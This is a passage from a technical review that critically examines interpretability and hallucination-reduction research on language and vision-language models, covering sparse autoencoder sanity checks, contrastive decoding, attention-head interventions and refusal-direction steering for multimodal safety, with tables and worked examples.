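Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features get their labels only after training, so the evidence that they mean something usually comes from standard scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested those scores by preventing parts of an SAE from learning.

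They trained SAEs with 73,728 features each on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a text-only model. In one version, they fixed the decoder, which holds the feature directions, at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine what activates each feature. In a third, which they call "soft-frozen", they trained the decoder but kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

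They then compared all versions on three main measures. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat x\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}.$$

Sparse probing picks the one feature that best separates examples with and without a concept, such as positive reviews, and measures how well that feature classifies new examples, where a score of 0.50 is chance. Causal editing copies feature values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". After a successful edit, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

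| SAE (BatchTopK type) | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the partly random SAEs match the trained ones. Their headline figures of 0.79, 0.69 and 0.73 come from the best partly random version for each measure, and no single version does that well on all three. Across several layers, two models and different types of SAE, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. So training helps, but less than one would hope from a method meant to discover a model's concepts.

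The "soft-frozen" version is also less random than its name suggests. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting one, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so each feature can move a long way towards something meaningful. When the team tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for only 0.31, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69. But sparse probing hardly changed, from 0.66 to 0.64, and causal editing was still 0.68. The SAE evidently doesn't need to learn its directions accurately to reach those two scores.

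The size of the dictionary partly explains the sparse probing result. Among 73,728 features, one is likely to separate positive from negative reviews fairly well even if its direction is random. In a test of automated labels, a language model described each feature and then used the description to predict which texts activate it. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one, so a label that predicts a feature's activity doesn't necessarily show that the original model uses the concept.

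A test on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features, shows the gap more directly. When some features were common and others rare, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the 3,200 features, missing almost all the rare ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Rare features also tend to be less stable in SAEs trained on real models. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that rare features in its largest GPT-2 SAE stayed active in only 58.5% of paraphrases, compared with 95.6% for common features.

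Korznikov and colleagues made one small comparison on images, between existing SAEs for four layers of CLIP's vision encoder and SAEs with random weights. For a selection of rarely active features, they looked for a common theme among photographs that activated each feature to different degrees. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had a clearer theme than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The team judged this by eye and gave no scores, so we can't tell from it how much of the text result also holds for images.

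### Features from vision models

A larger study of vision features reached a similarly cautious result. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained three types of SAE on three image encoders (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP) and three sets of photographs, which makes 27 combinations. To score how interpretable the features were, they adapted a method from text models:

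1. They divided each photograph into a 4 × 4 grid, and LLaVA-1.5 described every square.
2. For each feature, a language model received the descriptions for five photographs that activated it strongly, along with the activation in each square, and proposed a concept such as "branches".
3. Given only the concept and the descriptions for ten other photographs, five of which activated the feature strongly, the model predicted the activation in every square.
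4. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

All 27 combinations reconstructed the encoder's activations well, with an $R^2$ (a measure like explained variance) between 0.89 and 0.99. None reached an average interpretability score of 0.5. Averaging the nine combinations for each type of SAE shows how little the two measures have to do with each other:

| Type of SAE | Features active on a patch | $R^2$ | Average interpretability score |
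|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 50% | 0.93–0.99 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.90–0.99 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.89–0.99 | 0.35 |

Other common quality measures mostly did not agree with the interpretability score or with one another. The SAEs themselves may explain some of the low scores. If half of all features are active on every patch, the code is hardly sparse, and we shouldn't expect each feature to represent one concept. The procedure also loses information at each step. A brief description of a small square can't cover everything that might activate a feature, so a low score can mean either that the feature is unclear or that the description is inadequate.

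To control for the opposite error, the team shuffled the descriptions among the squares. The score for one SAE dropped from 0.35 to −0.01, so the language model had used the descriptions' content. This validates the scoring method but doesn't show that training the SAE mattered. Testing that would require running the same procedure on an SAE with random weights.

The team also asked 16 people to do the language model's task for two features. Their scores correlated with the model's at 0.62 over 14 photographs, with a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.87, so agreement could be anything from slight to very close. Most participants recognised the concepts of branches and water, which shows that at least some features have a theme that people can see.

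Other results from vision models are more favourable. Chiaburu and colleagues report that earlier SAEs trained on whole-image activations scored roughly 0.1 to 0.6 on a measure of whether a feature responds to similar images, while their own patch-level SAEs never exceeded 0.11. Interventions support a label better than either kind of score. In the experiments by Batra and colleagues described earlier, removing spatial features from a VLM lowered its accuracy on spatial questions. Such an effect is better evidence for a feature's label than a neat set of example photographs, provided that removing random features of equal strength doesn't have the same effect.

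### How the reading method decides the answer

Whether a visual token seems to mean anything also depends on how researchers translate it into words. The most common tool, LogitLens, takes an activation $h$ from the middle of the language decoder and treats it as if it came from the last layer. It applies the decoder's final normalisation and its output matrix $W_U$, which normally turns the last activation into word scores:

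$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(h).$$

Ideally, LogitLens would list "fork" near the top for a visual token that covers a fork. It often returns word fragments or unrelated words instead, and by this measure most visual tokens look uninterpretable.

A newer method, LatentLens, compares a visual token's activation with activations from text. It first runs a large collection of text through the language model and stores the activation of each word in its context. It then finds the stored activations most similar to the visual token's and displays their words with the surrounding text. The closest match to the fork's token might be "fork" in a sentence about a table setting. With this method, most visual tokens in the same models look interpretable.

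The two tools measure different things. LogitLens uses the output matrix, which is designed to predict the next word from the last layer, but a visual token in an earlier layer has no next word to predict. The token can carry information about a fork that later layers will use, even if its vector doesn't resemble the one for "fork" in the output matrix. A researcher who used only LogitLens might therefore miss word-like concepts in earlier layers and conclude that the decoder forms them only late in the network. The same limitation could affect the IC detector, which relies on LogitLens and had an AUROC of 88.1 in InstructBLIP but only 69.1 in Qwen3-VL.

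The higher count from LatentLens needs its own control, because a nearest-match search always returns something, and a large collection of text makes it more likely that a match will seem to fit. Researchers could show judges a token's matches alongside a patch from a different photograph and count how often they still accept the description. Photographs of dining tables can be described with many of the same words, so the strictest comparison would use a similar scene without the fork.

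## Do methods for reducing hallucination work for the reason given?

Researchers who develop a method for reducing hallucination usually explain why it works, but they mostly test whether it improves benchmark scores. If the explanation is wrong, the improvement may disappear with a different dataset, question format or baseline. Contrastive decoding is the best case to study because two teams have directly tested the explanation for why it works.

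### Subtracting a degraded run

For every word, contrastive decoding combines the logits from a run on the normal input with those from a run on a degraded input:

$$z = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{clean}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{degraded}}.$$

The strength $\alpha$ is usually 1. The degraded run should rely more on the language prior, so subtracting its logits should remove words that come from the prior. Three common versions differ in how they degrade the input:

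- Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image and keeps the question.
- Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image and puts a misleading instruction before the question.
- Self-introspective decoding (SID) changes neither. After the early decoder layers it keeps only the visual tokens that received the least attention, and runs the remaining layers on those.

The subtraction can also raise the scores of absurd words, so all three versions add a plausibility constraint. It removes every word whose probability in the clean run is below a fraction $\beta$, usually 0.1, of the top word's probability:

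$$\text{keep } w \text{ only if } p_{\text{clean}}(w) \geq \beta \max_{w'} p_{\text{clean}}(w').$$

The constraint uses only the clean run, so it has no connection with the theory about language priors.

For a yes/no question, only the margin matters, which is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". Suppose a model wrongly says there is a fork on the table, with a clean margin of 0.5, and that noise lowers the margin to 0.2. At $\alpha = 1$ the corrected margin is

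$$2 \times 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.8,$$

so the probability of the false "yes" rises from 62% to 69%. The correction made the error worse because the noise had made the model less sure of the fork. To reverse the answer, the degraded margin would have to be more than twice the clean one. A degraded margin of 1.4, for example, gives a corrected margin of −0.4, and the model says "no". The method therefore works only if the degraded input makes the model much more confident about the invented object than the real photograph does.

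### More "yes" answers and less chance

The opposite usually happens. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's random questions about COCO photographs. The model said "yes" 39.2% of the time with the normal input, 28.2% with VCD's noisy images and 23.6% with SID's reduced set of visual tokens. Subtracting these runs, which lean towards "no", pushes the answers towards "yes", whatever the photograph shows.

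The correct answer to half of POPE's questions is "yes", so this push toward "yes" raises accuracy when a model answers "yes" too rarely and lowers it when the model answers "yes" too often. In the table, greedy decoding means always choosing the highest-scoring word.

| POPE questions | Decoding | Accuracy (%) | "Yes" answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 87.1 | 39.2 |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 |
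| COCO, random | SID | 87.9 | 42.3 |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9 | 54.0 |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0 | 63.3 |
| GQA, adversarial | SID | 79.9 | 57.8 |

Yin and colleagues then built two sham methods that favour "yes" without using the image in any new way. One adds a request to answer "yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. They tested three models on three versions of POPE with COCO photographs. The second sham method was more accurate than VCD in all nine comparisons, and the first was more accurate than SID in eight.

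The plausibility constraint explains another part of the reported gains, because many studies compare contrastive decoding with plain sampling. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B is asked about a mobile phone that isn't there. It gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling produces the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the constraint removes any answer with less than a tenth of the top answer's probability, here 9.12%, so the model always says "no". With only two candidate answers, the constraint turns sampling into greedy decoding whenever the less likely answer has a probability below about 9.1%.

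With sampling on GQA photographs, the constraint without any contrast raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points over the nine comparisons. ICD raised it by 0.9 points, SID by 1.2 and VCD by 2.0. Yin and colleagues conclude that the constraint accounts for nearly all the gains, which fits the results for ICD and SID better than those for VCD. VCD also raised the share of "yes" answers in all nine comparisons, which may explain its extra gain.

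### What the contrast does to false answers

Yin and colleagues looked only at outputs. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, 2026) also measured what the contrast does inside LLaVA-1.5-7B. They asked the model 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photographs and kept the "yes" answers, of which 3,453 were correct and about 260 were false.

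For each question, they computed the clean margin minus the degraded margin, which is the shift that the contrast adds to the margin at $\alpha = 1$. A useful correction should lower the margin on false answers and leave it unchanged on correct ones. Their selectivity AUC is the probability that the contrast pushes a random false "yes" further away from "yes" than a random correct "yes".

| Method | Selectivity AUC (95% interval) | Mean shift, false "yes" | Mean shift, correct "yes" | False "yes" answers pushed further towards "yes" |
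|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 (0.49–0.55) | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 (0.60–0.67) | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 (0.66–0.72) | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's shift doesn't distinguish false answers from correct ones. SID's shift does to some extent, but only because it strengthens correct answers more than false ones, and it still pushes most false answers in the wrong direction. ICD shifts false answers in the right direction on average, but the shift is far too small compared with the median clean margin of 3.16.

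Part of the positive shift comes from how the team selected the questions. By definition, the clean run favors "yes" whenever the model gives a false "yes", and almost any disturbance will tend to shrink the margin between "yes" and "no". This doesn't help the method, because these are the answers it needs to correct.

Bendre and colleagues also report that, at every layer, whether an answer is false explains under 1% of the variance in VCD's shift and under 3% in ICD's and SID's. They take this as a sign that the relationship is too weak to be useful. But only 7% of the "yes" answers are false, and a difference between so small a group and the rest can't explain much variance. If the shifts are normally distributed for both true and false answers, SID's AUC of 0.691 corresponds to about 3% of the variance when 7% of the answers are false and about 11% when half are. The direction and size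 of the shifts are better evidence against the methods.

The selectivity is probably poor because the degraded runs keep much of the information about the object. A probe on their activations could still predict whether the object was present, with an AUC of 0.777 for VCD, 0.799 for SID and 0.940 for ICD, which leaves the image intact. The subtraction cancels whatever the original and degraded runs have in common.

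### Placebos and a planted effect

These measurements show that the contrast rarely does what its designers intended, but it might still improve results in some other way, or the selectivity test might be too crude. Bendre and colleagues ran four controls that address these possibilities.

The first placebo replaced each question's shift with the same constant for all 9,000 questions. A constant contains no information about any photograph, so it can only move the threshold between "yes" and "no". The team tried each method's average shift as the constant and also searched for the constant that gave the highest accuracy.

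| Method | Greedy (%) | With the contrast (%) | With its average shift as a constant (%) | With the best constant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.49 | 85.04 | 86.48 | 86.86 |
| ICD | 85.47 | 85.04 | 84.93 | 86.89 |
| SID | 85.47 | 85.89 | 86.43 | 86.89 |

The best constant has a slight advantage because the team chose it using the same questions they scored it on. The average shift has no such advantage, and it still beat the real contrast for VCD and SID. Gains on POPE therefore do not require a correction suited to each photograph.

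For captions, the team kept the plausibility constraint and removed the contrast. If the contrast causes the improvement over sampling, the improvement should disappear without it. The table gives $\text{CHAIR}_s$, the percentage of captions with an invented object, for 500 photographs and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
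| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Removing the contrast improved the score in five of the six comparisons, all except SID on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Greedy decoding beat everything else on all three models. A method presented as an improvement on ordinary decoding should therefore be compared with greedy decoding, which needs half as much computation as VCD because it runs the model once per word.

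Another placebo kept the constraint but replaced the contrast with random numbers from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, $\text{CHAIR}_s$ was 51.4 with noise matched to VCD and 51.5 with noise matched to SID, compared with 57.2 for VCD and 51.8 for SID. The specific pattern of the adjustments was therefore unnecessary for these scores. The results don't show that noise reduces hallucination, because the constraint alone scored 53.4. That is only about 2 points higher than with noise, and the 95% interval for a score based on 500 captions is about ±4 points.

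Bendre and colleagues used a positive control to test whether their selectivity measure could detect a real effect. They estimated with a probe whether each object was present, then built an artificial shift that pushed strongly against "yes" when the object was probably absent. This shift had an AUC of about 0.89. They then added weaker selective shifts to the real ones to find the smallest that the test could detect. For VCD, the smallest was 0.15, while the average size of VCD's own shifts, ignoring direction, was 3.64. An insensitive test is therefore unlikely to explain VCD's score near 0.5.

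Bendre and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the adjustments contain no information about hallucination in captions. They count how often the contrast raises the logit of an invented object, and find that it does so more than half the time for every method. But adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a rise in one word's logit means little by itself. The relevant comparison is between real and invented objects, and with SID the real ones gained more in all three models. Among the ten most likely words at each step, SID's adjustment averaged 0.51 for real objects and −0.19 for invented ones in LLaVA-1.5, 0.57 and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-VL, and 1.08 and 0.43 in InternVL3. VCD showed no consistent difference. SID's contrast seems to contain some information, but not enough for the method to beat greedy decoding.

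### Using the contrast for diagnosis

A contrast that fails as a correction might still help to find errors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, compare a normal run with one in which zeros replace the visual features. For each word $w$ they compute

$$\Delta(w) = \log p(w \mid \text{image}) - \log p(w \mid \text{zeros}).$$

A high value means the image made the word more likely, and a value near 0 suggests the word came from the language prior. The team describes the score as a heuristic that captures an association but doesn't establish a cause.

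The score is only weakly associated with hallucination. It separated hallucinated tokens from the others with an AUROC of 0.588 on 50 photographs and 0.574 on 100. When the score was averaged over whole sentences, the AUROC fell to 0.464. Zhao and colleagues attribute the modest token-level results to the small number of hallucinated tokens, but a small number makes an AUROC less certain without pulling it towards 0.5, the value expected by chance. If around 1% of tokens were hallucinated, the set of 100 photographs would contain roughly 100 such tokens, and the 95% interval for the AUROC would run from about 0.52 to 0.63.

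The comparison with simpler scores is also less favourable than it looks. The entropy of the model's word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.380 on the 50 photographs, which Zhao and colleagues count as worse than chance. Reversing that score would give an AUROC of 0.620, higher than the contrast's. A word's position in the caption would be another demanding baseline. In LLaVA-1.5, the average contrast fell from 0.39 in the first half of a caption to 0.07 in the second half, where hallucinations are more common. Position alone could therefore produce some of the association between contrast and hallucination, as it did for several detectors in the previous section.

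The two studies don't conflict. Diagnosis only requires a score that ranks hallucinated words differently from other words, while correction also requires shifts with the right direction and size. SID partly meets the first requirement and fails the second. The studies also measured different things. Bendre and colleagues calculated their AUC on yes/no answers, and Zhao and colleagues studied words in captions.

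### Fewer objects, fewer errors

Zhao and colleagues also use their score to penalise words that depend little on the image. In LLaVA-1.5 this lowered $\text{CHAIR}_s$ to 53.0, from 56.2 with beam search, which keeps several candidate captions at once. The captions also became shorter, which could alone explain the lower $\text{CHAIR}_s$.

For example, suppose a model writes 100 captions for photographs that contain 1,000 objects in total. Each caption mentions eight different objects. Of the 800 mentions, 720 are of objects in the photographs and 80 are hallucinated, and 60 of the hallucinations are among the last three objects in a caption. An intervention then makes the model stop after five objects.

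| Measure | Eight objects per caption | Five objects per caption |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated mentions | 80 of 800 | 20 of 500 |
| $\text{CHAIR}_i$ | 10% | 4% |
| Recall (share of real objects mentioned) | 72% | 48% |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

F1 combines precision $P$, the share of mentioned objects that are real, with recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The hallucination rate falls by more than half, although the model's visual perception is no better than before. Recall and F1 show that the shorter captions also leave out correct content. A more direct control is to cut the original model's captions to the length of the new ones and score them again. Any remaining difference can't come from length alone.

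In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, average caption length fell from 102.6 to 95.3 and recall from 76.4% to 74.6%. They report that $\text{CHAIR}_s$ divided by length still improved slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60. However, dividing the scores by the lengths in their main table gives 0.556 for the new method and 0.548 for beam search, which reverses the result. They may have counted length differently for the two calculations, but a gain that depends on how length is counted is too small to rely on. In the same table, VCD had a $\text{CHAIR}_s$ of 51.6, lower than that of beam search, with captions of similar length. But its recall was only 70.9%, so it left out more real objects.

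Interventions on attention heads have the same problem. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranked the heads in each layer of LLaVA-7B by how much attention they gave to the image, then switched off 15% of the heads in every layer, choosing the highest-ranked, the lowest-ranked or a random set. Hallucination rates roughly doubled without the highest-ranked heads and fell significantly without the lowest-ranked ones, but in the second case the captions were also shorter and F1 was lower.

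The random set controls for the damage that switching off any heads would do, but not for the shorter captions.

Asking a model directly whether an object is in an image can reveal a loss of accuracy that CHAIR doesn't measure. Yang and colleagues tested SPIN, an existing method that suppresses attention heads that focus little on the image. In the VLM Shikra, SPIN lowered $\text{CHAIR}_s$ from 54.6 to 38.6, so fewer captions contained invented objects. But when the model was asked over several turns whether objects were present, its accuracy on POPE's random questions fell from 80.8% to 64.7%.

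Their own method, D-LEAF, tries to avoid this by repairing heads. When a layer's attention to the image is unusually diffuse, D-LEAF mixes the attention pattern of its weakest heads with that of the most attentive head in the same layer:

$$A'_h = \gamma A_{\text{best}} + (1-\gamma)A_h.$$

With $\gamma$ between 0.7 and 0.9, most of the new pattern comes from the best head. In LLaVA, $\text{CHAIR}_s$ fell from 47.1 to 23.4, while accuracy on POPE's random questions rose slightly, from 86.6% to 87.8%. The POPE result suggests that the model can still recognise objects, but it doesn't show whether the captions mention as many. The main CHAIR comparison reports neither recall nor caption length, which matters because Yang and colleagues had themselves found that fewer hallucinations could come with shorter captions.

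### Turning down a "hallucination pathway"

Other researchers look for the parts of a model that cause hallucination and then weaken them. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, did this in five VLMs. On 1,000 adversarial POPE questions per model, they added noise to the visual tokens and restored one attention or feed-forward component at a time. They called the components with a larger effect when the model answered correctly the "grounding pathway", and those with a larger effect when it hallucinated the "hallucination pathway", which had between 6 and 30 components.

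They then multiplied the output of the hallucination components by 0.25 or 0.5. They chose the factor using 100 questions and tested it on 400 others, which reduces the risk that it works only on the test questions. Hallucination fell by 40% to 76% in relative terms, and accuracy fell by at most 2 points. Relative figures can make small changes look large. LLaVA-1.6's 40% reduction was from 5.0% to 3.0%. That is a drop from 20 questions to 12 if the rate covers all 400, or from about 10 to 6 if it covers only the half about absent objects.

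Liu and colleagues used three controls:

- Random components: they scaled the same number of randomly chosen components by the same factor in three models. Hallucination rose slightly on average, so the benefit depends on which components they weaken. Matching the number of components doesn't guarantee that the two interventions disturb the activations equally.
- Fixed directions: they changed the same components along a single direction in activation space. One version of this reduced hallucination less than scaling did, and another had no benefit. This suggests that one direction can't describe everything these components contribute.
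- Specificity: switching off the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance in every model. But they multiplied its output by 0, a much stronger change than the 0.25 or 0.5 for the hallucination pathway. A fair comparison would use the same factor for both.

None of these controls tests for a general shift towards "no". If accuracy stays the same while false "yes" answers fall, the model must be missing more objects that are present. Such an intervention would do the reverse of VCD, and could score well without using the image any better. The constant that Bendre and colleagues used would be a suitable placebo if it were set to produce the same number of false "yes" answers.

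Results on another benchmark, AMBER, are some evidence against a simple shift towards answering "no". With the same components and settings, false answers about relations between objects fell by 36–47% in three of the five models, but answers about attributes such as colour improved in only two. A uniform shift should help with attributes too, unless the models are much more confident in those errors.

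The labels of the two pathways need more support. Liu and colleagues emphasise that restoring a grounding component favours the correct answer when the model is right and the wrong answer when it hallucinates. But restoring part of the clean run moves the output towards the clean run's answer, so any component that carries the model's decision would probably show the same reversal. The reversal therefore doesn't show that these components ground the answer in the image.

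### Heads that depend on the question format

Even if an intervention works on yes/no questions, the components it changes may matter less for other question formats. In *Intervene-All-Paths*, Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ranked the attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B separately on each dataset, by how much each head's output raised the probability of correct words compared with hallucinated ones. The ranking from adversarial POPE questions about COCO photographs had a correlation of 0.84 with the ranking from questions about GQA photographs, but only 0.12 with the ranking from similar multiple-choice questions about COCO photographs. These heads seem to have more to do with the answer format than with hallucination in general.

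The path from the image to the answer also differs between formats. Qian and colleagues blocked the output tokens from attending to the visual tokens, so that image information could reach them only through the text of the prompt. Accuracy on the three versions of POPE fell by only 1.2 to 1.9 points, but the share of objects mentioned in captions that were hallucinated rose from 14.6% to 32.4%. An intervention on this direct path could therefore barely lower POPE accuracy and still make captions much worse.

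## Do safety steering directions hold across inputs and modalities?

The attention heads in the last example mattered for one question format and much less for another. Steering directions may depend just as much on the examples they come from. Researchers compute a direction from one set of examples, often plain text, and then apply it to requests that are worded differently or that include photographs or speech. A direction is useful as a defence only if it makes the model refuse harmful requests more often in those settings without making it refuse harmless ones much more often.

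### Building a direction and applying it

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, build a safety direction from text alone. They give a model harmless and malicious instructions, keep the harmless ones it answers and the malicious ones it refuses, and record the activation at the last token of each prompt. At each layer, the direction is the usual difference between averages, scaled to length 1:

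$$d = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}}, \qquad v = \frac{d}{\|d\|}.$$

The direction contains every average difference between the two groups, including unintended ones. If the malicious prompts are short commands and the harmless ones are long questions, $v$ partly represents the difference between commands and questions.

Researchers apply directions in three ways:

- Adding a fixed vector, $h' = h + \alpha v$, moves every input by the same amount.
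- Rescaling the component already present, $h' = h + \alpha (h \cdot v)v$, multiplies that component by $1 + \alpha$. At $\alpha = -1$ this removes it.
- Predicting a vector for each input, $h' = h + \alpha\, g(c)$, uses a small trained network $g$ that receives an activation $c$ from the request and outputs the vector to add.

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, $v = (1, 0)$, and the model refuses when the first coordinate is above 2.5. At first it answers all four of these requests:

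| Request | Before | Adding (4, 0) | Rescaling with $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (2, 1) | (6, 1), refused | (4, 1), refused |
| Harmful B | (0, 3) | (4, 3), refused | (0, 3), answered |
| Harmful C | (−1, 2) | (3, 2), refused | (−2, 2), answered |
| Harmless D | (−1, 0) | (3, 0), refused | (−2, 0), answered |

Rescaling leaves B unchanged because B has no component along $v$, and it pushes C further from refusal. It helps only where the model already leans towards refusing. Adding the fixed vector makes the model refuse all three harmful requests, but also D. C and D have the same component along $v$, so no rule based on that component alone can treat them differently. A network that predicts the vector could treat them differently because it also uses the second coordinate.

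Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, trained such a network for LLaVA-1.5. For each training request $X$, they appended one completion that shows the desired behaviour and another that shows the undesired behaviour. The difference between the two last-token activations is the target vector $z_X$. A two-layer network then learns to predict $z_X$ from the request alone by minimising

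$$\mathbb{E}_X\,\|z_X - g(c_X)\|^2.$$

The network is needed because the right completion varies between requests and nobody knows it in advance. For example, the model should refuse a request for help with a crime, but it may need to answer a question about an illness with advice to see a doctor.

### A text direction applied to pictures

D'Incà and colleagues first tested the rescaling method on Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL3.5 8B. They asked the models to caption safe and unsafe pictures while steering one layer at a time with the direction derived from text. For most layers, the steered models refused unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, so the direction carries over to images to some extent.

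However, it was not selective. Steering layer 10 of Gemma 3 made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe pictures. Larger values of $\alpha$ produced more refusals of unsafe pictures, but benign refusals also rose in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, and accuracy on ordinary visual questions fell. Gemma 3 had fewer benign refusals, but its safety was already getting worse at $\alpha = 2$.

The researchers traced this to a component that pictures share regardless of their content. In Gemma 3, both safe and unsafe pictures had a large component along the text refusal direction. In the two-dimensional example, suppose every picture adds 3 to the first coordinate, so that it is 2 for a harmless picture and 4 for a harmful one. Doubling gives 4 and 8, and the model refuses both.

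To correct this, they give the model randomly coloured images, average the activations and subtract that average, $\mu_{\text{neutral}}$, from the activation of each new picture. In the example, this turns 2 and 4 into −1 and 1. Their full method, MARS, then steers only inputs with a positive value:

$$s = \max\big(0, (h - \mu_{\text{neutral}}) \cdot v\big)\,v, \qquad h' = h + \frac{r}{\|s\|}\,s.$$

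Here $r$ is the distance from the centred activation to the nearer of the two text averages, one for answered requests and one for refused ones. Dividing by $\|s\|$ cancels the size of the component, so the formula reduces to $h' = h + rv$ whenever $s$ isn't zero. MARS therefore applies a yes/no test and then adds a vector. A picture whose component is just above zero still gets the full $rv$ added, so the position of the neutral average matters.

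The table shows refusal rates for harmless and harmful pictures, and accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images.

| Model | Harmless pictures refused (%) | Harmful pictures refused (%) | MMMU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | 18.2 → 43.3 | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 68.1 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 11.2 → 70.4 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
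| Qwen3-VL | 0.1 → 2.2 | 14.2 → 78.5 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 22.9 → 51.1 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

Centring made a large difference. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of harmless pictures and InternVL3.5 refused 63.9%.

D'Incà and colleagues claim that MARS preserves the models' usefulness. This is true of four models, but Qwen3.5 lost 12.6 points on MMMU, even though it refused harmless pictures the least often of the five after steering. A low refusal rate on harmless pictures therefore doesn't rule out damage on other tasks.

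Transfer to video varied more. The refusal rate for harmful requests with video rose from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5, where the same method had worked well on pictures.

The main ablation removes the layer choice, the centring and the gate in turn, but always keeps the refusal direction. A control that sends the same pictures through the gate but shifts their activations by $r$ along a random direction would show how much of the gain depends on the refusal direction.

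### Steering the vision encoder

D'Incà and colleagues steered the language decoder. Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, steered the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B, using the average activation for unsafe images minus the average for safe ones. They rescaled this component at every visual token in two groups of layers. Each cell gives the refusal rate for harmful images, then for harmless ones:

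| $\alpha$ | Component multiplied by | Layers 7–10 (%) | Layers 18–20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −3 | 96 / 88 | 84 / 20 |
| −2 | −1 | 82 / 30 | 82 / 26 |
| 0 | 1 | 84 / 32 | 84 / 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 84 / 24 | 82 / 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 94 / 60 | 82 / 32 |
| 2 | 3 | 70 / 44 | 84 / 38 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 / 8 | 80 / 66 |

In the early layers, doubling the component raised refusals of harmful images to 94%, but multiplying it by five cut them to 6%. Testing only $\alpha = 1$ would miss this drop and could lead someone to assume that stronger settings are safer. Reversing the component and tripling it also raised refusals, so the model doesn't simply refuse more as the component grows. Very strong settings may disrupt the model's image processing in general.

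Most of the apparent safety gains came with many more refusals of harmless images. Without steering, the model refused harmful images 52 percentage points more often than harmless ones. Steering in the early layers shrank this gap to 34 points at $\alpha = 1$ and 8 points at $\alpha = -4$.

Karamat and colleagues conclude that the later layers clearly separate safe from unsafe images but respond little to steering. When those layers were steered, refusals of harmful images stayed between 80% and 84%, but refusals of benign images ranged from 20% to 66%, so the later layers do respond. The table's widest gap between harmful and benign refusal rates, 64 points, also comes from those layers, at $\alpha = -4$. That result is tentative and needs retesting, because every rate in the table is an even number, which suggests 50 images per group. The fall in benign refusals from 32% to 20% would then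 be a difference of six images.

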